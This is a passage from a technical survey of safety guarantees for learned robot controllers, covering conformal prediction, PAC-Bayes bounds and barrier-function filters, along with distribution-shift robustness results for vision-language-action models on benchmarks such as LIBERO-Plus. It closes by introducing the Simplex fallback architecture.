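The controller's safety depends on the model's three-standard-deviation bounds covering its real error, and the rejection test only partly checks this. With normally distributed errors and 30 measurements, two measurements outside the bounds are enough to reject a run. But if the bounds failed 5% of the time, about 18 times as often as they should, the run would still pass more than half the time. The method also assumes that the next stretch of path will be like the last, so it would not account for a patch of ice ahead.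 On rougher ground, the vehicle stayed within its path limits, but the learned model performed no better than the cautious one, even with data from the same configuration.

### Allowing for what has not been learned

A controller can also keep a running estimate of how wrong its learned model is and size its safety margin to match. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) does this with a barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A safety filter limits how fast h may fall and tightens the limit as h approaches zero, so the state never leaves the safe set if the model is correct.

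The robot's dynamics include an unknown term d(x) that may change over time. A neural network learns d during operation, and a new version is ready about twice a second. Ten times a second, the system calculates a bound D on the network's error using conformal prediction, which turns recent prediction errors into a bound that holds with a stated probability. The filter then makes the smallest change to the desired command that keeps the robot safe for every d within D of the network's prediction. When the network predicts badly, D grows and the robot stays further from obstacles.

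In simulation, Pan and colleagues compared this with adaptive filters that assume d = φ(x)a with fixed features. Their results show what happens when the premises fail one at a time:

| Features | Coefficients | Time over the safety limit | Deepest violation, averaged over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Constant | 0% | None |
| Wrong | Constant | 91.8% | About 3 mm |
| Correct | Varying as sin t | 42.5% | About 7 cm |

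Neural Barriers had no violations in any of these cases, but that result used an error bound estimated from differences between successive measurements, which Pan and colleagues describe as an approximation. Their theorem uses a different bound, which requires known limits on how quickly the true d and the robot's state can change. Under the varying force, the robot stayed an average of 2.62 m from the obstacle with the theorem's bound and 0.36 m with the estimated one. A worst-case filter that learned no model stayed 1.59 m away, so the version of the learning method covered by the theorem was the most cautious of the three.

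The stated probability was 60% in simulation and 90% in flight. Like the 95% intervals of Fisac and colleagues, it applies to each prediction, not to a whole flight.

Pan and colleagues also flew a 38 g quadrotor in a 7.6 m/s wind from fans. It had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles. All the flights used the estimated bound, so the theorem does not cover them. With the four versions of Neural Barriers, the quadrotor was too close between 0.38% and 1.43% of the time, averaged over five flights per version. The version with the most violations began adapting after about four seconds of data, and let the quadrotor come up to 12 cm too close. With the adaptive filters that used fixed features, the quadrotor was too close 53% of the time. With the worst-case filter, it was too close 0.06% of the time, but it stayed an average of 27 cm farther away than required, compared with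 12 to 18 cm for Neural Barriers.

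## Statistical guarantees and changes of distribution

Pan and colleagues' safety filter needed a bound on one unknown term in the equations of motion. The conditions that a drone meets when flying among trees, or an arm meets when picking up unfamiliar mugs, are much harder to specify. A statistical guarantee requires only examples of these conditions, provided that future conditions come from the same distribution D as the examples.

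### PAC-Bayes control

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) treat a whole environment, such as one arrangement of obstacles or one object to grasp, as one sample. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They assume that the engineer has N environments drawn independently from the distribution D and can calculate the cost, from 0 to 1, of running any policy in each. If a collision has cost 1 and a clean run has cost 0, the expected cost is the failure rate.

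The policy with the lowest cost on the N environments may owe its score to luck, especially if it was the best of many candidates. PAC-Bayes theory therefore adds a penalty for letting the data influence the choice. Before seeing any environments, the engineer picks a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies. The algorithm then uses the environments to choose a second distribution, the posterior P, and the robot draws its policy at random from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled environments,

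C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

C_D is the expected cost in new environments from D, and C_S is the average cost in the N training environments. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is zero if the data had no influence. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over 50 policies and the posterior puts all its weight on one, KL is ln 50, or 3.9. The logarithm with δ grows as we require more confidence in the bound. With these 50 policies and δ = 1%, the whole penalty is 0.24 for 100 environments and 0.026 for 10,000.

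The algorithm chooses P to minimise the right-hand side, so it moves P away from the prior only if this reduces the training cost by more than it increases the penalty. The bound holds for any prior, but a poorly chosen one usually gives a weak guarantee.

### Guaranteed and measured success

Majumdar and colleagues tested this on three tasks. A simulated vehicle drove at 2.5 m/s for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders, steering by a weighted sum of inverse distances along 20 sensor rays. A simulated arm used a neural network to choose a grasp from a depth image. A real 75 g drone flew past obstacles at 2 m/s. Each guarantee in the table holds with 99% confidence and comes from a slightly tighter version of the bound above.

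| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 50 candidate policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Driving, 50 candidate policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Driving, ten adjustable weights | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

A hundred times more data hardly improved the driving policy but raised the guarantee by eight points. Letting the algorithm adjust the ten weights freely gave a better policy but a weaker guarantee. In the grasping task, the penalty also seems to have improved the policy itself, since a network trained on cost alone succeeded on only about 78% of new objects.

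A separate test set can give a tighter guarantee. The grasping policy succeeded on 820 of 1,000 test objects. The ordinary binomial calculation then gives a success rate of at least 79% with 99% confidence, compared with 70.6% from PAC-Bayes. But this method requires 1,000 extra objects, while PAC-Bayes needs only the training set.

The drone's guarantee applies to simulated environments, so it carries over to the real drone only if the simulator is accurate. Twenty flights are a weak check of that, because a drone with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in 18 or more of them about one time in eleven. The flights also did not test real perception, because the drone had no obstacle sensor and a computer calculated the sensor readings from motion-capture data.

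The guarantee averages over policies as well as environments. A guaranteed success rate of 88% could mean that every policy fails in 12% of environments, or that 12% of the policies always fail. The difference matters to an operator whose robots each draw one policy and keep it, because in the second case some robots could always fail. Majumdar and colleagues leave guarantees for a single fixed policy to future work.

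N is the number of environments, so a thousand camera frames from one room count as one sample. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues point out in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) that a robot's data are sequential and heavily correlated, which violates the independence that most learning algorithms assume. Treating the frames as independent would make the penalty far too small.

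### A generative model as the prior

A good prior over the weights of a neural network is hard to write down. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) get one from a generative model, a program that produces artificial environments. For an arm that has to grasp mugs, the program might produce hollow cylinders. They generate many small sets of these environments and train one policy on each. The prior gives these policies equal probability, and the posterior shifts probability towards those that do well on the real dataset.

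The generative model need not be accurate, because the guarantee comes from the real environments and holds for any prior. If the cylinders are nothing like mugs, none of the policies will do well on the mugs, and the guaranteed performance will be low.

Agarwal and colleagues also use a different form of the bound. If R is the expression under the square root above, then

C_D(P) ≤ (√(C_S(P) + R) + √R)²

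For a posterior with no training failures, the limit on the failure rate is 4R instead of √R. With 1,000 environments and a posterior concentrated on one of 50 policies, it drops from 8.0% to 2.5%. For drone navigation and mug grasping, the method guaranteed success in 80–95% of new environments. These environments must again come from the same distribution as the real dataset, because the generative model widens the choice of policies but not the conditions under which the guarantee holds.

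### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction, which Neural Barriers used to bound its model's error, starts from an existing predictor or controller. Suppose a hospital delivery robot predicts its own stopping distance, and its designer wants a margin that is large enough in 95% of stops.

1. The robot makes 99 calibration stops. The score of each stop is the distance by which the robot overran its prediction.
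2. The designer sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest, say 12 cm.
3. The robot adds 12 cm to every later prediction.

The next stop then stays within its margin with probability at least 95%. This probability is called the coverage. The proof assumes only that the 100 scores, 99 old and one new, are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 in 100 chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the others. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but if a robot's brakes are wearing out, its stops are not, because the newest score tends to be the largest.

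For N calibration scores and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. A 5% error rate therefore needs at least 19 calibration runs. The margin is valid whatever the shape of the distribution and however bad the predictor, though a bad predictor makes it wide.

The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new stops, so a set with unusually short overruns can give lower coverage. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note that the coverage of a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution when scores are independent and continuous. With 99 stops in the set, this means the true coverage falls below 90% in about one calibration out of 40.

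### Coverage on wet floors

Suppose that 5% of the robot's stops are on wet floors, and that it overruns its 12 cm margin on all of them but never on a dry floor. The margin still covers 95% of stops, so the guarantee holds. Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage and the figure for one condition, such as wet floors, conditional coverage. PAC-Bayes bounds are also marginal, so a robot with a guaranteed success rate of 95% could fail at every attempt on a wet floor.

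The designer can fix this by calibrating separately for wet and dry floors, but that requires at least 19 wet stops, which would take about 380 stops in normal use to collect. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so calibrating for each would require at least 19,456 stops, even if all the combinations were equally common.

This remedy is unavailable for a condition that varies continuously, such as the thickness of the water film. Statisticians have proved that if a method guarantees 95% coverage at almost every thickness, whatever the distribution, its margin at any given thickness must be infinite with probability at least 95%.

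The proof compares two worlds that differ only in a narrow band around a chosen thickness, say 0.3 mm. In the first world, nothing unusual happens in the band, while in the second the robot slides more than 100 m. The band is so narrow that the calibration stops will almost certainly miss it, so the calibration data look the same in both worlds and the method returns the same margins. In the second world, its margin inside the band has to exceed 100 m about 95% of the time, so it must do so in the first world too. The same argument works for any distance in place of 100 m.

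The theorem does not apply if the designer accepts coverage over broad groups or makes an assumption about the distribution, such as that stopping distance changes gradually with the thickness of the water film. In the second case, the guarantee depends on that assumption.

### How far coverage can fall

Now suppose that calibration took place in summer, and in winter the robot meets wet floors more often. A common measure of such a shift is the total variation distance, ρ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If s is the new score and q the threshold, then for any fixed q

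P_winter(s > q) ≤ P_summer(s > q) + ρ

because "s > q" is itself an event. Averaging over the calibration data gives an error rate of at most ε + ρ. The argument assumes that the new case is independent of the calibration data. If wet floors become 15% of cases instead of 5% and nothing else changes, ρ is 0.1, so coverage can fall from 95% to 85%. With the 12 cm margin from the example, it does.

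Feldman and colleagues use a looser bound. In their method, a person watches a robot's runs and stops any that look unsafe, and conformal prediction marks out a region of states around the recorded errors. The region should contain at least 1 − ε of future errors. If the distribution of errors moves by ρ, their limit on the share of errors outside the region is

ε + N/(N + 1) · (2ρ − ρ²)

For ε = 5%, N = 99 and ρ = 0.1, this formula gives 24%, while the simple argument gives 15%. The formula comes from a more general theorem, whose proof swaps the new case with a calibration case. After the swap, each case sits where the other's distribution is expected, so the shift counts almost twice. In the paper's setting, the recorded errors are independent of the new one, so the 15% limit also applies.

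Both figures are worst cases. Feldman and colleagues simulated a quadcopter that sometimes hit pillars in either half of a room, and calibrated the region on 25 errors with ε = 5%. When the recorded errors came from both halves, the share of missed errors stayed near 5% regardless of how often the quadcopter started in each half. When they came from only one half, the share rose steeply as starts in the other half became more common, staying fairly close to the theoretical limit.

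### Building the shift into the guarantee

Majumdar and colleagues extend PAC-Bayes control to any new distribution D′ whose KL divergence from D is at most a stated number B. They first bound the failure rate under D as before, then find the highest failure rate under D′ that this limit on the divergence allows.

In the test, the change of distribution lowered the guarantee much more than the policy's success rate. The obstacles had radii between 0.1 and 1.1 m, and the average was 11 cm larger in the new environments than in training. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary method guaranteed 93.0% success under the training distribution. The extended method guaranteed 80.3% under every distribution within B = 0.0819 of it, and the policy's measured success under the new distribution was 91.8%. With 5,000 environments sampled from the new distribution instead, the guarantee there would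 have been 89.0%, but the policy's success rate would have been only slightly higher, at 92.1%.

The engineer has to know B before deployment. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it in their experiment because they had defined both distributions. B is infinite if D′ includes anything that D rules out. If a robot was trained without wet floors, this method gives no guarantee in a building where 1% of the floors are wet, whereas the total variation bound weakens by only one percentage point.

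### Shifts that the controller causes

The distribution shifts with outside changes, such as those in weather and buildings, but also because of the controller itself. Changing the policy changes the states the robot visits, and therefore the distribution of errors.

Feldman and colleagues show this with a simulated quadcopter whose planner did not know about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of runs. They marked out the region that should contain 90% of its errors and tried several ways of using it, with 50 runs each. Forbidding the planner to enter the region reduced crashes only to 32%, because the quadcopter avoided the marked states but flew along new paths and hit the corners of the obstacles. The region had contained 90% of the old policy's errors, but the new policy's errors all fell outside it because the planner could no longer enter it.

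A second design used the original planner until its planned path entered the region, then switched to a backup that steered towards a recorded safe flight. The robot follows the old policy until the switch, so the calibration remains valid up to then. Crashes fell to 14%. The theory limits crashes without a warning to 10% of 52%, or 5.2%, but it does not cover crashes after a warning, when the backup is flying. The design needs no estimate of the shift as long as the starting conditions stay the same, but it depends on a working backup, and Feldman and colleagues describe their overall safety guarantee as heuristic.

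The same problem affects safety filters whose margin comes from data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) examines barrier-function filters like the one in Neural Barriers. The designer runs some policy, records the model's largest error in each run, and uses conformal prediction to choose a margin r. The filter allows for model errors of up to r. But the filter is a new policy, and the model's errors may be larger under it.

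They give an example in which this breaks the guarantee completely. The robot must keep x ≥ 0. Its model is x' = u, but the true plant is x' = −(1 + x)u, so the motor turns the wrong way. During calibration, the command is always u = −0.1, which in reality moves the robot away from the boundary, so every run is safe. (The values here are for illustration.) For ten-second runs starting between x = 0 and x = 1, the 95% margin comes out at r = 0.63. The filter then requires

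u ≥ r − γx

where γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. With γ = 0.5, the required command is positive at every starting position, and a positive command drives the real robot towards the boundary. Every run leaves the safe set within about two seconds.

A larger margin r would not help. At x = 0, the filter requires a command of at least r, and the model's error is then at least 2r. The error therefore exceeds the margin for every positive r, and increasing r only makes the robot leave faster.

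### Carrying a guarantee from one policy to the next

If errors change only gradually with the policy, the designer can update the policy in small steps and allow for the shift at each one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for a car driving near a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and plans to stay clear of every path within a radius r of the prediction. But the pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new plan may invalidate the old radius.

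The method starts with a radius that is certainly large enough, 2 m in their example. The car drives the resulting plan many times and records the pedestrian's largest deviation in each run, and conformal prediction turns these deviations into a radius q that is valid for the current plan. Before using a smaller radius, the method adds an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan:

‖change in the pedestrian's path‖ ≤ β · ‖change in the car's commands‖

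where β depends on the length of the plan and on how strongly the car and the pedestrian respond at each step.

The allowance depends on the new plan, which in turn depends on the new radius. A simplified case shows how to resolve this. Suppose that reducing the radius by 1 m changes the pedestrian's path by at most κ metres. The new radius must then satisfy r_new = q + κ(r − r_new), which gives

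r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

With r = 2 m and q = 0.8 m, the new radius is 1.2 m for κ = 0.5 and 1.7 m for κ = 3. The radius shrinks less in each round when the pedestrian reacts more strongly. If q stays the same, repeated rounds bring the radius down towards q. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that their full method converges under a similar limit on the strength of the interaction.

The 2026 method for safety filters works in the same way. It recalibrates the margin after each round and budgets for how much the model's error may grow at the next update. The budget comes from an analysis of how sensitive the robot's trajectory is to changes in the margin. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the method provides the first stability and safety guarantees for such filters.

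The planning method requires, in advance, a safe first radius and limits on how strongly everyone reacts. A safe first radius is usually easy to find, because the designer can choose a very large one, as long as the car can still find a plan. The limits on reaction are much harder to justify. A pedestrian who decides at the last moment whether to cross may respond to a tiny change in the car's speed by taking a completely different path, and no finite β can bound that response. Even a finite β can be huge, because differences may compound from step to step. A difference that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

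Each update also needs many runs. To make the coverage hold for the particular calibration set, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues lower the permitted error rate by √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of runs in the round and δ is the chance that coverage still falls short. For a 5% error rate and δ = 1%, this requires more than 921 runs per round. The formula is conservative, since for independent, continuous scores, using the largest of only 90 would give the same guarantee. Each round also has its own 1% risk, so after 50 rounds the chance that coverage fell short in at least one may be as high as 40%.

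### Where the size of the shift comes from

The total variation bound is simple to apply only if ρ is known. An operator can estimate ρ for wet floors by counting how often they occur, if nothing else has changed. For camera images, no finite sample can put a useful upper limit on ρ without further assumptions. Two sets of images may look alike even though their distributions have no image in common, in which case ρ is 1 and the bound is worthless.

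Feldman and colleagues point out that using fewer features of the state never increases the distance. If the score depends on position alone, a change in speed that leaves the positions of the errors unchanged does not affect coverage. In the hospital example, only the distribution of overruns matters, and it is far easier to study than the distribution of images. But the robot has to make stops in the new conditions to measure the overruns there. With 19 or more such stops, the designer could calibrate a new 95% margin directly, without knowing ρ.

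## How large robot policies behave in changed conditions

Designers can rarely bound the distribution shift in advance when a policy acts on camera images, so researchers change the conditions and count how often the policy succeeds. Much of this testing is on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA begins as a vision-language model, a neural network trained on a huge number of images and texts. Developers then train it on recorded robot demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the butter in the basket", into arm movements.

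OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, combines two image encoders with a language model of seven billion parameters and learned from 970,000 demonstrations on many kinds of robot. It divides the range of each component of a movement into 256 intervals and represents each interval by a token that the language model rarely used. The later models π0 and π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, use a second, smaller network to produce continuous movements. World action models, a related type, usually start from an image or video generator and also learn to predict what the camera will see next.

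No exact certificate of the kind described earlier covers these models. A VLA takes in whole images, so a proof would need equations for how a scene such as a kitchen looks from every angle. The claim that a VLA works in general therefore rests on measured success rates, which depend on the conditions the testers choose.

### Seven changes to forty tasks

A common benchmark is LIBERO, in which a simulated arm performs 40 household tasks. Several VLAs succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but in scenes very like those in the demonstrations. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the scenes in seven ways:

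- Camera: the outside camera moves up to twice as far away, moves around the scene, or turns by 2° to 10°.
- Start pose: the arm's joints start at different angles.
- Wording: a language model rewrites the instruction.
- Light: the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- Background: the walls, floor or table have new textures.
- Noise: the images contain blur or fog.
- Layout: the scene contains extra objects, or the target object has moved.

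Of the 14,000 variants generated, 10,030 remained after the removal of those that all or most of the tested models could solve. Each model was trained only on the original LIBERO demonstrations and had one attempt at each variant. The table gives success rates in per cent before the removal. The removal changed each of the rates for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, by no more than about five percentage points.

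| Model | Original | Background | Light | Wording | Layout | Noise | Start pose | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 19.3 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 37.2 | 59.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 50.3 | 4.3 |

Changes to the camera and starting pose lowered success rates the most overall. Success on the original tasks predicted robustness poorly. UniVLA beat π0 on those tasks but did far worse than π0 when the images were noisy or the layout was new.

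### What the models relied on

Much of the robustness to light came from a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with a wrist camera succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero. The wrist camera also helps when the outside camera moves, because it travels with the hand and its view of the object stays the same. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained without a wrist camera succeeded in 16.8% of the tests that changed the outside camera's view.

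Extra objects made little difference to several of the models, but moving the target caused a large drop in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that these models had learned the target's usual position more than its appearance.

The good scores for reworded instructions are also misleading, because a policy that ignores the instruction is unaffected by rewording. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite of tasks that vary the object, and considerably worse only on long tasks. When the instruction named a different object from the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In one run, the instruction named the butter, but the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

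Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction has the same sign as

s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁

The interaction between two changes is zero if their effects multiply, so that two changes that each halve the success rate reduce it to a quarter when combined. The measured values were consistently negative, so pairs of changes lowered success more than multiplication would. Multiplication alone would give OpenVLA-OFT a success rate of about 23% with both a new camera and a new start pose, based on the rates in the table. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the light, background and layout usually change together.

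### Training on the changes

Fei and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT on changed scenes. They replayed the original demonstrations in these scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, more than 20,000 in all. The new data varied the camera, wording, light, background and noise, and added objects. It contained no new start poses or moved targets.

Extra training data that included camera changes raised success with new cameras from 55.6% to 92.8%. The data did not include changes in start pose, and success from new start poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Even the new cameras were only modestly new to the model, because they differed from the training cameras by just 5°.

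### The scores in late 2026

The official protocol, as *DIVA* (2026) describes it, allows no LIBERO-Plus data in training and computes the total score over all 10,030 variants. By late 2026, several models evaluated this way had scored above 80%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its world action model, also called ΔWAM, and 85.7% for π0.5.

ΔWAM's first place is doubtful. Weighting its seven separate rates by the benchmark's task counts gives a total of 82.8%, while the same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%. Unless the testers used a different mix of variants for ΔWAM, its reported total and its separate rates cannot both be right.

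Other scores are hard to compare because the tests differ. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of up to 81.1%, but on a fixed sample of 1,506 variants. *ΔWAM* lists two results for π0, 53.6% and 69.4%. π0's success rate with new cameras was 13.8% in one and 61.0% in the other, so the details of training and testing can matter as much as the choice of model.

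Models with nearly equal totals can also have opposite weaknesses. The table adds *Leap-VLA* (2026), *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and w²VLA, which Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues present in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). All totals are as published.

| Model | Total | Camera | Start pose | Light | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
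| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 |
| w²VLA | 69.7 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| *PLaW-VLA* | 72.7 | 41.5 | 73.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 55.2 |
| π0.5 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 89.7 |
| *ΔWAM* | 87.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 96.4 |

The first three totals lie within half a point of each other. w²VLA would be a much better choice than Leap-VLA for a workshop where the lighting changes through the day but the camera is bolted down, while Leap-VLA would be much better where someone sets the camera up on a tripod every morning. Each total reflects the benchmark's mix of changes, in which camera changes make up 16% of the variants, and few workplaces have that mix.

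Tsagkas and colleagues explain why w²VLA does so badly with new cameras. The model marks the target's position on a grid over the image, then learns which hand movement goes with each position. If a camera looks straight down and each pixel covers 1 mm of table, shifting the camera by 5 cm moves the target 50 pixels in the image, and the hand misses the target by 5 cm.

The same model scored 88.6% with both the original and the reworded instructions, because a separate planner translated each rewording into the same standard command before passing it to the policy. The policy also received the objects' positions from the simulator, while the other models had to infer them from images.

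New cameras and start poses are still the main weakness of most models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six open models and found average success rates of 58.3% with new cameras and 60.4% with changes to the robot. *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 80.0% overall for a full run, with 94.9% under new lighting but 65.7% with new cameras and 60.8% from new start poses.

### More data or a better method

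A model can become more robust without being trained on more conditions. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the part of the network that outputs movements. At each step, this part picks a local set of axes, expresses the movement along them, and converts the result back to the robot's fixed coordinates. The modified model succeeded in 69.7% of attempts with new cameras, compared with 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, and in 66.0% of attempts from new start poses, compared with 37.2%.

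Yu and colleagues made a tighter comparison by keeping the policy's architecture, data and training budget fixed. The original model learned to generate an image of the near future alongside its actions. Their version instead predicts the features that a separate, frozen network computes from that image. Success on the sample of LIBERO-Plus rose from 65.3% to 80.0%. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a planner that directs a frozen VLA, with gains of 2.2 to 7.0 points under all seven kinds of change, none of which appeared in training.

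Data from earlier training may explain part of the differences between models, because the official protocol excludes LIBERO-Plus data but not other robot data with varied cameras, lighting and starting poses. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from the variety of viewpoints and robots in its pretraining. Variety alone cannot be enough, because OpenVLA also trained on demonstrations from many robots but succeeded in only 1.1% of attempts with new cameras.

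In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining directly. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with no robot training on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, using 50 demonstrations per task. The model succeeded in 50.3% of attempts. Pretraining it on 25,000 RoboTwin demonstrations in randomly varied scenes raised the success rate to 79.7%, while pretraining it instead on 232,600 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, the collection used to train OpenVLA, lowered the rate to 30.2%. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, pretraining on either of these datasets or on a third one lowered the success rate from 53.8% to between 27.8% and 35.4%. A large and varied dataset helped only if its robot and tasks were similar to those in the test.

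In the same study, success rose as training included more varied scenes. Adding 100 randomised demonstrations per task to the original 50 raised success on RoboTwin's standard scenes from 50.3% to 78.5%, and adding 500 raised it to 88.2%. But each step added demonstrations as well as new scenes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Separating them would require fixing the number of demonstrations and varying only the number of scenes they come from.

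### Trials on real robots

Real robots get far fewer trials than simulated ones. *ΔWAM* includes tests on two robots, with three trials for each task and condition, each scored from 0 to 1 to allow for partial progress. In a task of moving ingredients in a specified order, π0.5 scored 0.73 in the standard setting and 0.53 under red light, but only 0.10 under green light or with a new background. In the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests, π0.5 had succeeded in 96.9% of attempts with new lighting, which included coloured light, and in 94.6% with new backgrounds. Three trials are very few, and π0.5 was fine-tuned differently for the two tests, but its simulated scores did not predict such a fall.

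ΔWAM scored 0.60 on the ingredients task both under green light and with a new background, close to its 0.63 in the standard setting. On the whiteboard-wiping task, however, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.20 with a new background.

Tsagkas and colleagues tested a change that LIBERO-Plus does not include. They trained policies on pairs of a skill and an object, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm, with 16 demonstrations of each pair. They then swapped the pairs, for example by asking the robot to rotate the banana. Each attempt could earn three points, one each for the right object, the right skill and completing the task. Over four such scenarios, with six attempts at each combination, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the trained pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones. It usually went to the right object but performed the skill it had learned with that object. w²VLA scored 91.7% on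 the swapped pairs, and lost 8.3% in one scenario when unfamiliar objects, such as a drinks can, replaced the trained ones.

Tsagkas and colleagues used few demonstrations and froze most of π0.5 because training all of it led to severe overfitting. So its failure here is evidence about fine-tuning on a small dataset, and it might transfer skills better after training on more pairs.

Real tasks can also be difficult when nobody deliberately changes the conditions. On 11 tasks in RoboChallenge, a public test on physical robots, Ye and colleagues report success rates of 33.6% for their model and 12.7% for π0.5. Both models exceed 96% on LIBERO. If a robot rarely succeeds under standard conditions, its success rate cannot fall much in new ones, so a small drop is not evidence of robustness.

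These trials are weak evidence about robots in unfamiliar homes, where the furniture, objects, lighting and camera height may all be new. A simulated test in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer because it combines unseen objects with unseen environments. π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts to pick up objects and place them in containers when the objects were familiar, 70% when they were unfamiliar, and 50% when the environment was unfamiliar too.

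### Familiar conditions or familiar tests

An optimistic explanation for the improvement since 2025 is that, with enough varied data, training already covers conditions that are new to the user. The retraining on LIBERO-Plus supports this for cameras, and Ye and colleagues' randomised scenes support it for data close to the task. If this holds at a larger scale, a company could collect demonstrations in more and more homes until the data covered most of what a robot would encounter in the next one.

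A more sceptical explanation is that benchmarks contain only the changes their designers thought of, and models improve mainly on those. LIBERO-PRO, a different set of changes to the same tasks, gives some support to this view. In one part, objects swap places while the instruction stays the same. In another, the instruction names a different object in the scene. Xu and colleagues report that π0.5 averaged 11% success on LIBERO-PRO and never exceeded 38% in the first part or 1% in the second. On LIBERO-Plus, where targets move but do not swap places, π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of the layout variants. The two tests may have used different fine-tuned versions of the model, but the gap is very large.

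The two explanations are compatible, because broad data may work well for the conditions it includes and poorly for others. The disagreement is about how far the benefit extends to changes that nobody deliberately added to the training data. In the LIBERO-Plus retraining it extended only a little. Adding new cameras, lights and textures raised success from new start poses by 8.6 points. Yet the methods of Yang, Yu and their colleagues improved robustness without adding new conditions to the data, so a poor result on a change missing from the training data does not prove that only more data could help.

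It would be useful to train a model on six of the seven kinds of change, test it on the seventh, and compare the result with that of a model trained on none, repeating this with each kind left out in turn. If broad data produces general robustness, success on the omitted change should rise nearly as much as success on the others. The experiment would take few resources in simulation, but it would cover only changes on the designers' list.

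A test in real homes would avoid that limit. One group would train several copies of a model, each on the same number of demonstrations but collected in 5, 20 or 80 homes. A second group, with no part in the training, would then choose new homes at random and record the conditions it found there. Since attempts in the same kitchen are not independent, each home should count as one trial. If a robot completed a set task at its first attempt in all of 20 such homes, its success rate across homes of that kind would be at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

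On the optimistic view, the gap in success rates between training homes and new ones should shrink towards zero as the number of training homes grows, even under conditions that no benchmark lists. On the sceptical view, the gap should shrink for familiar changes, such as lighting and wall colour, but failures from unlisted causes should continue at about the same rate.

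## Detecting that the guarantee no longer applies

A robot does not need a guarantee for every home if it can detect when it has left the conditions its guarantee covers. The designer adds a monitor that checks those conditions during operation and a simpler controller that takes over when they no longer hold. This works only if the monitor triggers the switch early enough and the simpler controller can cope with the new conditions.

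### The Simplex architecture

The standard design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running plant. It combines an unverified controller, here the learned one, with a verified fallback, a monitor and a switching rule. At each control step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
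2. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe if it had to take over.
3. If it could, the robot carries out the learned controller's command. If not, the fallback takes over.
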